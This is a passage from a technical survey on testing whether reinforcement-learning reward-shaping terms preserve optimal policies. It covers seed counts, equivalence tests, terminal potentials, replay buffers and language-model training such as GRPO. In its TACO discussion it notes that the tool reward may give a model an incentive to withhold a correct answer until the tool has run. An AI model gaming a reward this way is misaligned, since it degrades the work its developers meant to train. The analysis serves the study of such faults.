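An experiment by Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) is harder to interpret. In *RECREG*, they trained agents to collect rewards in a grid world while obeying a safety rule, with an automaton tracking how close the agent was to breaking the rule. They added a shaping term based on the automaton's state to the cost of a violation. When they derived the potential by solving the automaton with a smaller discount factor, their own method converged to a suboptimal policy, and a simpler method that subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward collapsed to very safe behaviour that earned no reward. A potential based on the number of steps back to the automaton's initial state improved both methods.

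This may be another correct term that slows learning, or the term may be faulty. The policy that learns to avoid violations doesn't discount costs until a violation occurs, while the printed shaping formula uses an ordinary discount factor throughout. If the code follows the printed formula, the term is not potential-based for that learner. The potential that worked also has an infinite value once the agent has broken the rule, which the usual guarantee does not allow. We can't tell from the training curves which explanation is right, but computing cycle sums with the learner's own discount could show whether the discounts really differ.

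### Policies trained on learned rewards

Gleave and colleagues also trained agents on the rewards they had compared in PointMaze. The table gives the average return under the true reward, over nine seeds for the newly trained agents. For the "Wall moved" column, they trained new agents in a maze with the wall in a different position. The last column gives the return of AIRL's generator, the policy AIRL trains while it learns a reward from demonstrations.

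| Reward used for training | Original maze | Wall moved | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.19 | −6.59 | – |
| Regression | −5.47 | −6.30 | – |
| Preferences | −5.57 | −5.04 | – |
| AIRL, state only | −27.3 | −22.7 | −5.43 |
| AIRL, state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 | −5.05 |
| Mirage | −30.4 | −29.1 | – |

The generators did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished AIRL rewards did terribly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards are reasonable on the transitions the generator makes but not on those a new agent tries. A shaping term learned alongside an agent could have a similar hidden fault. The tester should therefore freeze the term and train new agents with it, rather than rely on the agent that trained alongside it.

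With the wall moved, agents trained on the preference reward scored higher on the true reward, R, than agents trained on R. No policy can beat the optimal one in expectation, so either training on R fell short of the optimum or the averages are still noisy. The group trained on R is therefore not a perfect standard.

### How many runs are enough

The noise can be severe when rewards are sparse. In the robot tasks, an agent without shaping either found the goal by chance and then learned quickly, or never found it and scored zero throughout. Most of the results are averages over five runs. If shaping made no difference and each run had a 50% chance of success, two groups of five runs would still differ by at least two successes about a third of the time.

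Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how the number of seeds affects the risk of false positives and false negatives. They warn that estimates of these error rates can be wrong when the data violate a test's assumptions. For example, returns that are either zero or high are far from the normal distribution that a t-test assumes.

*Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) examines how often 95% confidence intervals computed by resampling the runs miss the true value, and concludes that the intervals are untrustworthy with fewer than 100 seeds for each combination of algorithm and environment. It estimates that using enough seeds would take at least 20 to 50 times more computation.

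An ordinary significance test is also a poor way to show that F makes no important difference, because a comparison with few runs will often find no significant difference even when F does harm. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes a test that starts from the opposite assumption. The tester first chooses a margin δ, the smallest difference that would matter, and assumes that the true difference is at least that large. The groups count as equivalent only if the test rejects this assumption in both directions. At the 5% level, this happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and δ.

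Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 in both groups and δ is 5. With five runs per group, the interval extends almost 12 either side of the observed difference, so the groups can't pass even if their observed averages are identical. Passing would then take at least 23 runs per group. Observed averages usually differ somewhat even when the true averages are equal, so an 80% chance of passing requires about 70 runs per group.

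The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the results. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), which compares language models, 5 of 10 pairs are equivalent at a margin of 0.02 and all 10 at 0.03. For a shaping term, the margin δ should be the largest loss of base return that the designer will accept. If the designer doesn't mind an improvement, the tester only needs to show that the shaped group is not worse by δ or more.

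That paper also includes a variant clearly outside the set of equivalent models, to show that the measurements can detect a difference. A tester can do the same by training a group with a deliberately faulty term. If this group also passes, as it would in the running example at r = 1, a pass for F is only weak evidence that F is potential-based.

Another group of agents, trained on R plus only the potential-based term fitted to F, can help explain a failure. These agents get much the same hints as those trained on R + F, but without the residual. If they do well and the agents trained on R + F do badly, the residual is the likely cause. If both groups do badly, the potential is probably a poor guide for this learner.

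### Solving both tasks exactly

In a small environment with known dynamics, the tester can use value iteration instead of training an agent, which avoids noise and effects specific to the learning algorithm. Value iteration repeatedly applies the recursive equation for Q until the values stop changing. The tester runs it under R and under R + F to find the best return for each action in each state, then compares the full set of optimal actions in every state, because a task can have several optimal policies and potential-based shaping preserves all of them.

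This version catches the faulty term at r = 0.15 because it checks B even if no episode starts there. At r = 1, the term still passes because the optimal actions are the same with and without it.

The gaps between action values are more informative, because a potential-based term leaves them unchanged. As the advantages for r = 1 showed, the faulty term reduces the gap at A from 1.9 to 1.8 and at B from 0.9 to 0.7, although it changes no optimal action.

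If every move has a certain outcome, unchanged gaps also prove that F is potential-based on the possible transitions. Let V(s) be the best return from s under R, and V'(s) the best return under R + F. If each action falls short of the best one by the same amount under both rewards, then

R + F + γV'(s') − V'(s) = R + γV(s') − V(s)

on every transition. R cancels, which leaves

F = γ[V(s') − V'(s')] − [V(s) − V'(s)].

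This is the potential-based form with Φ = V − V'. The conclusion no longer depends on the base reward. If outcomes are random, the same argument applies to the average of F over the next states, so terms that differ from a potential-based one only by S'-redistribution also pass.

### Two learners that must make the same updates

Wiewiora's result leads to an exact test of training code, which needs a candidate potential Φ. It can come from the designer, from a fit, or from the formula V − V'. The test has four steps:

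1. Record a sequence of transitions with their base rewards.
2. Give one Q-learner any initial table and the reward R + F.
3. Give another the same table with Φ(s) added to every estimate for s, and the reward R.
4. Feed both the same transitions in the same order, with the same α and γ, and compare the change in each estimate.

If F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), both learners' estimates change by the same amounts. Suppose the changes have been identical so far, so that the second learner's estimates still equal the first's plus Φ. On the next transition, the added Φ contributes γΦ(s') to the second learner's target and subtracts Φ(s) from its error. The first learner receives the same total as shaping reward, so both make the same update.

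If F is wrong on some transition, the two learners' updates first differ when that transition occurs. In the running example, the potentials are 0, 1 and 2, the shaped learner's table starts at 0, and α is 0.1. On B→C with no base reward, the initialized learner moves its estimate from 1 towards 1.8, a change of 0.08. The shaped learner's estimate also changes by 0.08 with the correct shaping term of 0.8, but it changes by 0.1 with the faulty term of 1. The difference of 0.02 is α times the error in F.

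If the tables differ, F does not match this Φ but may match another, so a fitted potential is a better choice than the designer's guess. If the tables agree throughout, apart from rounding error, F has the potential-based form on every transition in the sequence.

Checking F directly against the formula would take less work, but this test also covers the rest of the training code. For example, if the shaping function uses γ = 0.99 and the learner uses 0.95, the updates differ by 0.04αΦ(s') even though the shaping function looks correct on its own.

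Wiewiora also proves that after the same experience, the two learners choose their next action with the same probabilities, provided that these depend only on differences between the estimates in a state. Most common rules meet this condition, including choosing the highest estimate with occasional random moves. With the same random numbers, two complete training runs should therefore match step by step, so a single seed is enough. In practice, rounding error can break a tie differently in the two runs and make them diverge, so replaying recorded transitions is more reliable.

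The result extends to Sarsa and other methods that learn from temporal-difference errors. A neural network has no table to initialize, but the tester can add Φ(s) to the output of the copy trained without the term, including when the code uses that output to compute targets. The same cancellation then makes the two copies' errors and gradients equal, as long as Φ stays fixed and the code does not clip or rescale the rewards.

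## Episodes that end and potentials that change during learning

The comparison of two learners works only if Φ stays fixed, and most of the guarantees so far also assume that the agent acts forever. But many tasks end, for instance when a robot falls or a language model finishes its answer, and many learned potentials change during training.

### What is left when an episode ends

The discounted sum of a potential-based term over T steps is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). In an endless run, γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. If the episode ends at s_T, this term remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to end.

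In the running example, suppose episodes start at B and end as soon as the agent enters A or C. The base reward is 0.5 for ending in A and 0 for ending in C. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, the shaping is −1 for going to A and 0.8 for going to C. The shaped returns are −0.5 and 0.8, so the agent wrongly prefers C, although both shaping values have the potential-based form. If A and C both have potential 0 instead, the shaping is −1 for either move and the agent correctly prefers A.

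Grześ pointed out this problem in 2017. The standard remedy is to set Φ to zero at every terminal state. Müller and Kudenko cite Grześ for this remedy, as does Bahrpeyma, who adds that a learned potential will not necessarily meet this condition, so the code has to impose it.

Giving all terminal states the same nonzero potential K is not enough when γ is below 1, because γ^T K depends on the episode length T. With γ = 0.9 and K = 1, γ^T K is 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten. When γ = 1, any common value works.

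Setting the terminal potential to zero does not make the last shaping term zero. The correct term is −Φ(s), where s is the state the agent leaves. If the code skips shaping on that step, the agent keeps a leftover shaping reward that depends on its behaviour. The correct term can look wrong to a designer, because a potential that rises towards the goal produces a large penalty just as the agent succeeds. Müller and Kudenko keep their potential below 0.9 so that a goal reward of 1 outweighs this penalty.

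We can build the terminal condition into the earlier tests by adding one end state. Every final transition leads to this state, whose only outgoing transition is a self-loop with zero shaping. When γ is below 1, the self-loop forces the end state's potential to be zero. At γ = 1, it allows any potential. All episodes should therefore share the same end state, because separate end states could have different potentials and the tests could miss the fault.

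Some learners treat a time limit as an interruption and use their value estimate for the last state in place of the later rewards. The last state should then keep its ordinary potential. If the learner counts no rewards after the limit, the episode really ends there and the potential there must be zero.

### A constant bonus for every step

EPIC's formula turns a constant bonus of c per step into zero for every γ, which is correct in an endless task when γ is below 1. But if the agent can end the episode, the bonus rewards it for continuing.

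Suppose the agent receives a constant bonus c per step and can finish on its next step for a base reward of r. At γ = 0.9, it earns c + r by finishing and 10c by never finishing, so it avoids the goal whenever r is less than 9c. At γ = 0.99, the threshold rises to 99c, so a bonus of 0.02 per step is enough to make it avoid a goal reward of 1. A constant penalty has the opposite effect and can lead the agent to crash early to end the episode.

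At γ = 0.9, the bonus requires a potential of −10c in every ordinary state. The end state has potential 0, so a potential-based bonus would have to be 10c on the final step. The actual bonus is only c, and the shortfall of 9c equals the threshold above.

EPIC can also detect this if its state distribution always returns the end state. The canonicalized value is then

F(s,a,s') + γF(s',end) − F(s,end)

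where F(s,end) is the shaping for ending the episode at s. The constant bonus gives γc on every step that continues the episode and 0 on the final step. A correct term gives 0 on both. Sampling the end state along with ordinary states is riskier, because the formula would then need values for impossible jumps out of the end state. A correct term would have the value γΦ(s') on such a jump, not zero.

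### Comparing episode totals

If F is potential-based and terminal potentials are zero, the discounted shaping total of every complete episode is −Φ(s_0). The simplest test for a log is therefore to group the episodes by starting state, sum γ^t F over each one, and compare the totals within each group. This requires neither a candidate potential nor evaluating F on new transitions. The constant bonus c fails the test because, at γ = 0.9, it totals 1.9c over a two-step episode and 2.71c over a three-step episode from the same starting state.

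Suppose every possible episode from one starting state has the same total, and the agent can reach an end from every state it can visit. Then F is potential-based on all transitions the agent can reach from that starting state. Two episodes that share their steps up to a state s and then separate must have equal totals from s onwards. The negative of this common total serves as Φ(s), as with conservative terms.

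In a real log, it helps to compare totals from every state that appears more than once, not just from the starting states. This gives more comparisons and avoids discounting late errors heavily. At γ = 0.99, an error of 1 on step 500 changes the total from the start by less than 0.01.

### States that never recur

When a language model writes an answer, its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. Each new token (a word or part of a word) makes the text longer, so no state recurs. The states form a tree, so there are no cycles and, as in the example on the integers, there are never two routes between the same two states to compare.

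Any shaping term that depends on these states and the next token therefore passes the cycle and route tests. Fitting a potential also leaves no residual, as with logs of runs that never revisit a state. For example, a bonus for every use of the word "therefore" has a potential at γ = 1, the number of times the word has appeared, but the bonus still changes which answer is best.

Here, a shaping term can fail to be potential-based only because the final potentials must be zero. Suppose a prompt has L possible complete answers and the tree has N states. The tree then has N − 1 transitions and, because the L final potentials are fixed at zero, N − L free potentials. This leaves L − 1 independent checks, which together require all L answers to have the same shaping total. The same applies to any agent whose state includes its full history.

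This test is convenient for language models, since many training methods already sample several answers to each prompt. If the shaping term's totals for any two of those answers differ, the term fails the test.

### Two claims about language models

An appendix to *Beyond Imitation* (2025) claims policy invariance for shaping at γ = 1 in tasks of finite length with deterministic transitions. The shaping term added to the reward is Φ(s') − Φ(s), where Φ can be any function of the state. According to its proof, the sum of Φ(s) and the shaped value of each state satisfies the original recursion.

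A recursion of this kind starts at the end of the episode, where the shaped and original values are both 0. Adding Φ to the shaped value there gives Φ(s_T) instead of 0, so the proof needs Φ to be zero, or at least the same, for every finished text. Without this condition, the claim would cover any reward on individual tokens, including the bonus for "therefore".

The paper's own reward may well be safe. It compares the probabilities that two versions of a model assign to each token, and the corresponding potential is a difference between two value functions, which are normally zero once an episode has ended.

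*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of an image. The model is prompted for a short answer before the code runs and again after it has reasoned about the result. A checker scores each answer 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The reward for using the tool is the later score minus the earlier one.

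In their appendix, they interpret the score as a potential with γ = 1. The tool reward is then Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1), and they cite the invariance theorem with its condition that terminal potentials are zero. Meeting this condition would require a final step that subtracts Φ(s_2), but the reward they describe has no such step. The tool reward is 2 when the tool turns a wrong answer into a right one and 0 when both answers are right. Two responses to the same prompt can therefore have different total tool rewards, so the reward fails the test.

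The missing step may give a model an incentive to hold back a correct answer until the tool has run. Feng and colleagues give the tool reward a weight of 0.15. Ignoring their other adjustments, a model that is right both before and after using the tool receives a reward of 1, while one that is wrong before and right after receives 1.3.

They argue that taking the difference prevents the opposite trick, where the model writes its answer early so that both prompts copy it. This argument is sound, but it does not cover a model that holds its answer back. The tool reward also applies to the reasoning before the tool call, unless the call made the answer worse. Logging how often the earlier answer is right would show whether the incentive to hold back matters in practice.

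Feng and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the full system. They note that they normalize the reward within a group of responses and apply it to whole responses rather than single steps, and that the short answers only approximate a state's value. Their 7-billion-parameter model still averages 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best similar agent, so a shaping term can be useful even if it changes the optimal policies.

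### What group normalization does to shaping

Feng and colleagues build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt. They use groups of eight. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A correct shaping term has the same total for every response to a prompt, so subtracting the mean removes it. If the method uses only these totals, a correct term has no effect on training, and the tool reward can have an effect only because its totals differ between responses.

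Potential-based shaping can still help a learner that calculates a separate return from each token onwards. From state s, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s), which does not depend on the next token. In a standard policy-gradient method, subtracting such a number from the return can reduce noise without changing the average update.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a residual that looks negligible in a test become large in training. Suppose one of eight responses has a shaping total of 2 and the others have 0. After normalization, these become about 2.6 and −0.4. The normalized values would be the same if the total were 0.002 instead of 2.

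Adding the shaping to the base reward before normalizing usually avoids this, because variation in the base reward keeps a small fault small after normalization. But if all eight responses are wrong and get the same base reward, the fault is the only difference between their rewards, and normalization magnifies it. A tester should therefore compare the rewards both before and after normalization.

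Normalizing each step's reward by subtracting a running mean is equivalent to adding a constant bonus or penalty to every step, which gives the agent an incentive to lengthen or shorten episodes. Dividing by a running standard deviation can also break the telescoping sum if the divisor changes during an episode, because each potential appears on two consecutive steps and the two terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the base reward and the shaping separately.

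### A potential that changes while the agent acts

Let Φ_t be the version of the potential at step t. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a changing potential can preserve the optimal policies if the shaping term is

γΦ_{t+1}(s') − Φ_t(s).

The potential added when the agent arrives at a state is then the same one subtracted when it leaves, so the sum telescopes to −Φ_0(s_0) as before. Bahrpeyma's statement of the theorem requires the potentials to stay bounded in an endless task. In a task that ends, the terminal potential must not depend on the agent's actions, and the usual choice is again zero.

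A natural mistake is to calculate both parts from the current version, as γΦ_t(s') − Φ_t(s). If we stop training and test this term, it passes every test, because each version has exactly the right form. But over the whole run, the shaping total is −Φ_0(s_0) plus

Σ γ^t [Φ_{t−1}(s_t) − Φ_t(s_t)]

where the sum starts at t = 1. The agent gains whenever the potential of a state falls between its arrival and its departure.

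In the running example, suppose the potential of A stays at 0, while the potential of B is 1 when the agent arrives and 0.5 when it leaves. The agent then receives 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of shaping reward over the trip A→B→A. With Devlin and Kudenko's term, it receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.

If the potential of B recovers while the agent is away, the agent can repeat this forever, for a discounted total of 0.45/0.19, or about 2.37. With a base reward of 0.1 for staying at A, staying forever is worth only 1, so the agent keeps circling instead. A learned potential could cause this if it falls in familiar states and rises again as the network forgets them.

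The mistake is harmless if the potential changes only between episodes. If the potential changes by at most η per step, the extra sum is at most γη/(1 − γ), which is about 0.1 for η = 0.001 and γ = 0.99.

The safest implementation calculates the potential once when the agent arrives, stores it, and uses the stored value again when the agent leaves. To check this, each log entry should record:

- the shaping reward and the discount factor
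- the two potential values and the version of Φ that produced each
- whether the episode ended, and whether it only reached a time limit

The tester can then check that each arrival value equals the next departure value, and that the last arrival value is zero if the episode really ended. Episode totals are comparable only if the episodes start in the same state and with the same version of Φ.

### What replay buffers change

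Many learners keep past transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. If the potential changes, the code must decide which version to use for old transitions. Bahrpeyma distinguishes these cases:

| Shaping reward in the buffer | Within one original run | Across the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored as first paid, using Devlin and Kudenko's term | Telescopes | Mixes many versions of Φ |
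| Both potentials recalculated | Telescopes | Uses one version until the next update |
| Only the arrival potential recalculated | Does not telescope | Mixes old and new versions |

Storing shaping rewards as they were first computed can make a correct system fail a test on the whole buffer. Suppose the potentials in the running example start at 0, 1 and 2 and later all rise by 1. The buffer contains early values of 0.9 for A→B and −1 for B→A, and a later value of −0.1 for A→A. At γ = 0.9, A→A requires Φ(A) = 1. Then A→B requires Φ(B) ≈ 2.11, but B→A requires Φ(B) = 1.9. No single potential fits the buffer, even though the shaping rewards telescoped in every original run. The tester should check each run separately, or recalculate all the values with one version of Φ.

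Recalculating only the arrival potential is an error because it adds the change in Φ(s) to every old transition out of s. If all potentials have risen by 1, each old transition gains a bonus of 1.

Recalculating both is correct for the current version of Φ, but the learner's targets change whenever Φ does. Bahrpeyma suggests updating Φ only at set intervals and then clearing or reweighting the buffer, and reports finding no controlled comparison of these choices.

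### A vision-language potential as a test case

In their method for robot tasks, Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero in terminal states and, in all other states, to 0.9 times a number between 0 and 1 from the learned preference model. Because the potential changes during learning, they cite Devlin and Kudenko's result for changing potentials and recalculate the shaping rewards in the replay buffer after each update.

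Bahrpeyma considers the guarantee unverified because the description leaves unclear whether both potentials are recalculated. They probably are, since Müller and Kudenko's formula uses the same Φ for both. If so, each version of Φ satisfies the 1999 theorem on its own, while the 2012 theorem covers a different construction. It is still uncertain how well the learner performs with a series of changing targets.

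Their episodes always run for a fixed 500 or 280 steps, so whether the terminal condition applies depends on how the code treats the time limit. An error here would matter little because, at γ = 0.99, the discounted potential left at the end is at most 0.006 after 500 steps and 0.054 after 280, while each step with the object in place earns 1. The pseudocode also takes the potential directly from the network, without scaling it or setting it to zero at terminal states. This is probably shorthand, but a tester should check the code.

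One of their experiments supports the guarantee. In a door-opening task, they replaced the vision-language model with labels of known accuracy and ran each setting 20 times. Even when every label was wrong, the agents still learned to optimize the base reward, although they tended to do worse than unshaped agents early on.

### Potentials that depend on the action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed potentials over pairs of states and actions in 2003. The shaping term is

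γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a)

where a' is the agent's next action. Such a term fails the tests for a state potential by design, because it depends on both actions. To test it, we can treat each state-action pair as a node in the graph. The cycle, route and fitting tests then work as before.

A shaping term that passes these tests can still change which action the agent prefers if its potential depends on the action. The term's total telescopes to −Φ(s_0,a_0), which depends on the first action. The learned value of each action is therefore too low by Φ(s,a), and the agent must add Φ(s,a) back before choosing an action.

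Suppose the base reward for staying at A is 0.1. Staying forever is worth 1, and going to B and back before staying is worth 0.81. A designer who wants to encourage staying at A gives that action a potential of 1 and all other actions a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 0 for staying and 0.81 for going to B, so an agent that picks the higher shaped value goes to B, even though the designer wanted to encourage staying. Adding the potentials back restores the values of 1 and 0.81.

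Harutyunyan and colleagues combined this idea with a changing potential. Their method takes any advice reward and learns an action-dependent potential whose shaping term should match that reward. The potential starts at zero, so they conclude that the agent has nothing to add back. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this method can change the optimal policy.

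The telescoping sum suggests why. For a decision at step t, the remaining shaping total is −Φ_t(s,a), not −Φ_0(s,a), and by then the potential is no longer zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that the shaping equals the advice reward on average once the potential has converged. The agent then optimizes the base reward plus the advice, the combination that made their unprotected agent loop on the grid. Their method learned that task faster than an unshaped agent, so a test of 100 episodes did not reveal the problem.

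### Terms that are safe without a state potential

Other methods add an arbitrary exploration bonus and later subtract it. The version that Forbes and colleagues call Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation subtracts all the accumulated bonuses on the last step, adjusted for discounting. The bonuses usually depend on the agent's history, so few states recur, but the episode-total test still works because every episode's total should be zero.

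The adjustment can be very large. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 500-step episode requires a final penalty of about 150. Penalties this large may be one reason such methods perform poorly in long episodes. Forbes and colleagues tried several of these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, and none did better than the uncorrected exploration bonus.

Their alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), lets the shaping total depend on the agent's actions. It requires only that the optimal actions under the base reward remain equally good after shaping and that all other actions remain worse. In its ideal form, it changes a shaping value only when one of these conditions would otherwise fail, and only by as much as necessary.

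We can apply this to the faulty term in the running example. If the base reward for staying at A is 1, the faulty term changes no optimal action, so ADOPS leaves it alone. If the base reward is 0.05, ADOPS lowers two values:

| Transition | Faulty term | After ADOPS, just below | Correct potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | 1 | 0.995 | 0.9 |
| B→C | 1 | 0.845 | 0.8 |

The corrected term still fails the test for a state potential, but staying at A is optimal again. The appropriate test is therefore to solve the task exactly with and without the shaping.

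ADOPS uses the learner's own value estimates because the true optimal values are unknown. Forbes and colleagues found that it performed better than the uncorrected exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. Errors in the estimates can still make ADOPS correct the wrong action. The tester should therefore check the estimates' accuracy, especially where two actions have nearly equal values.
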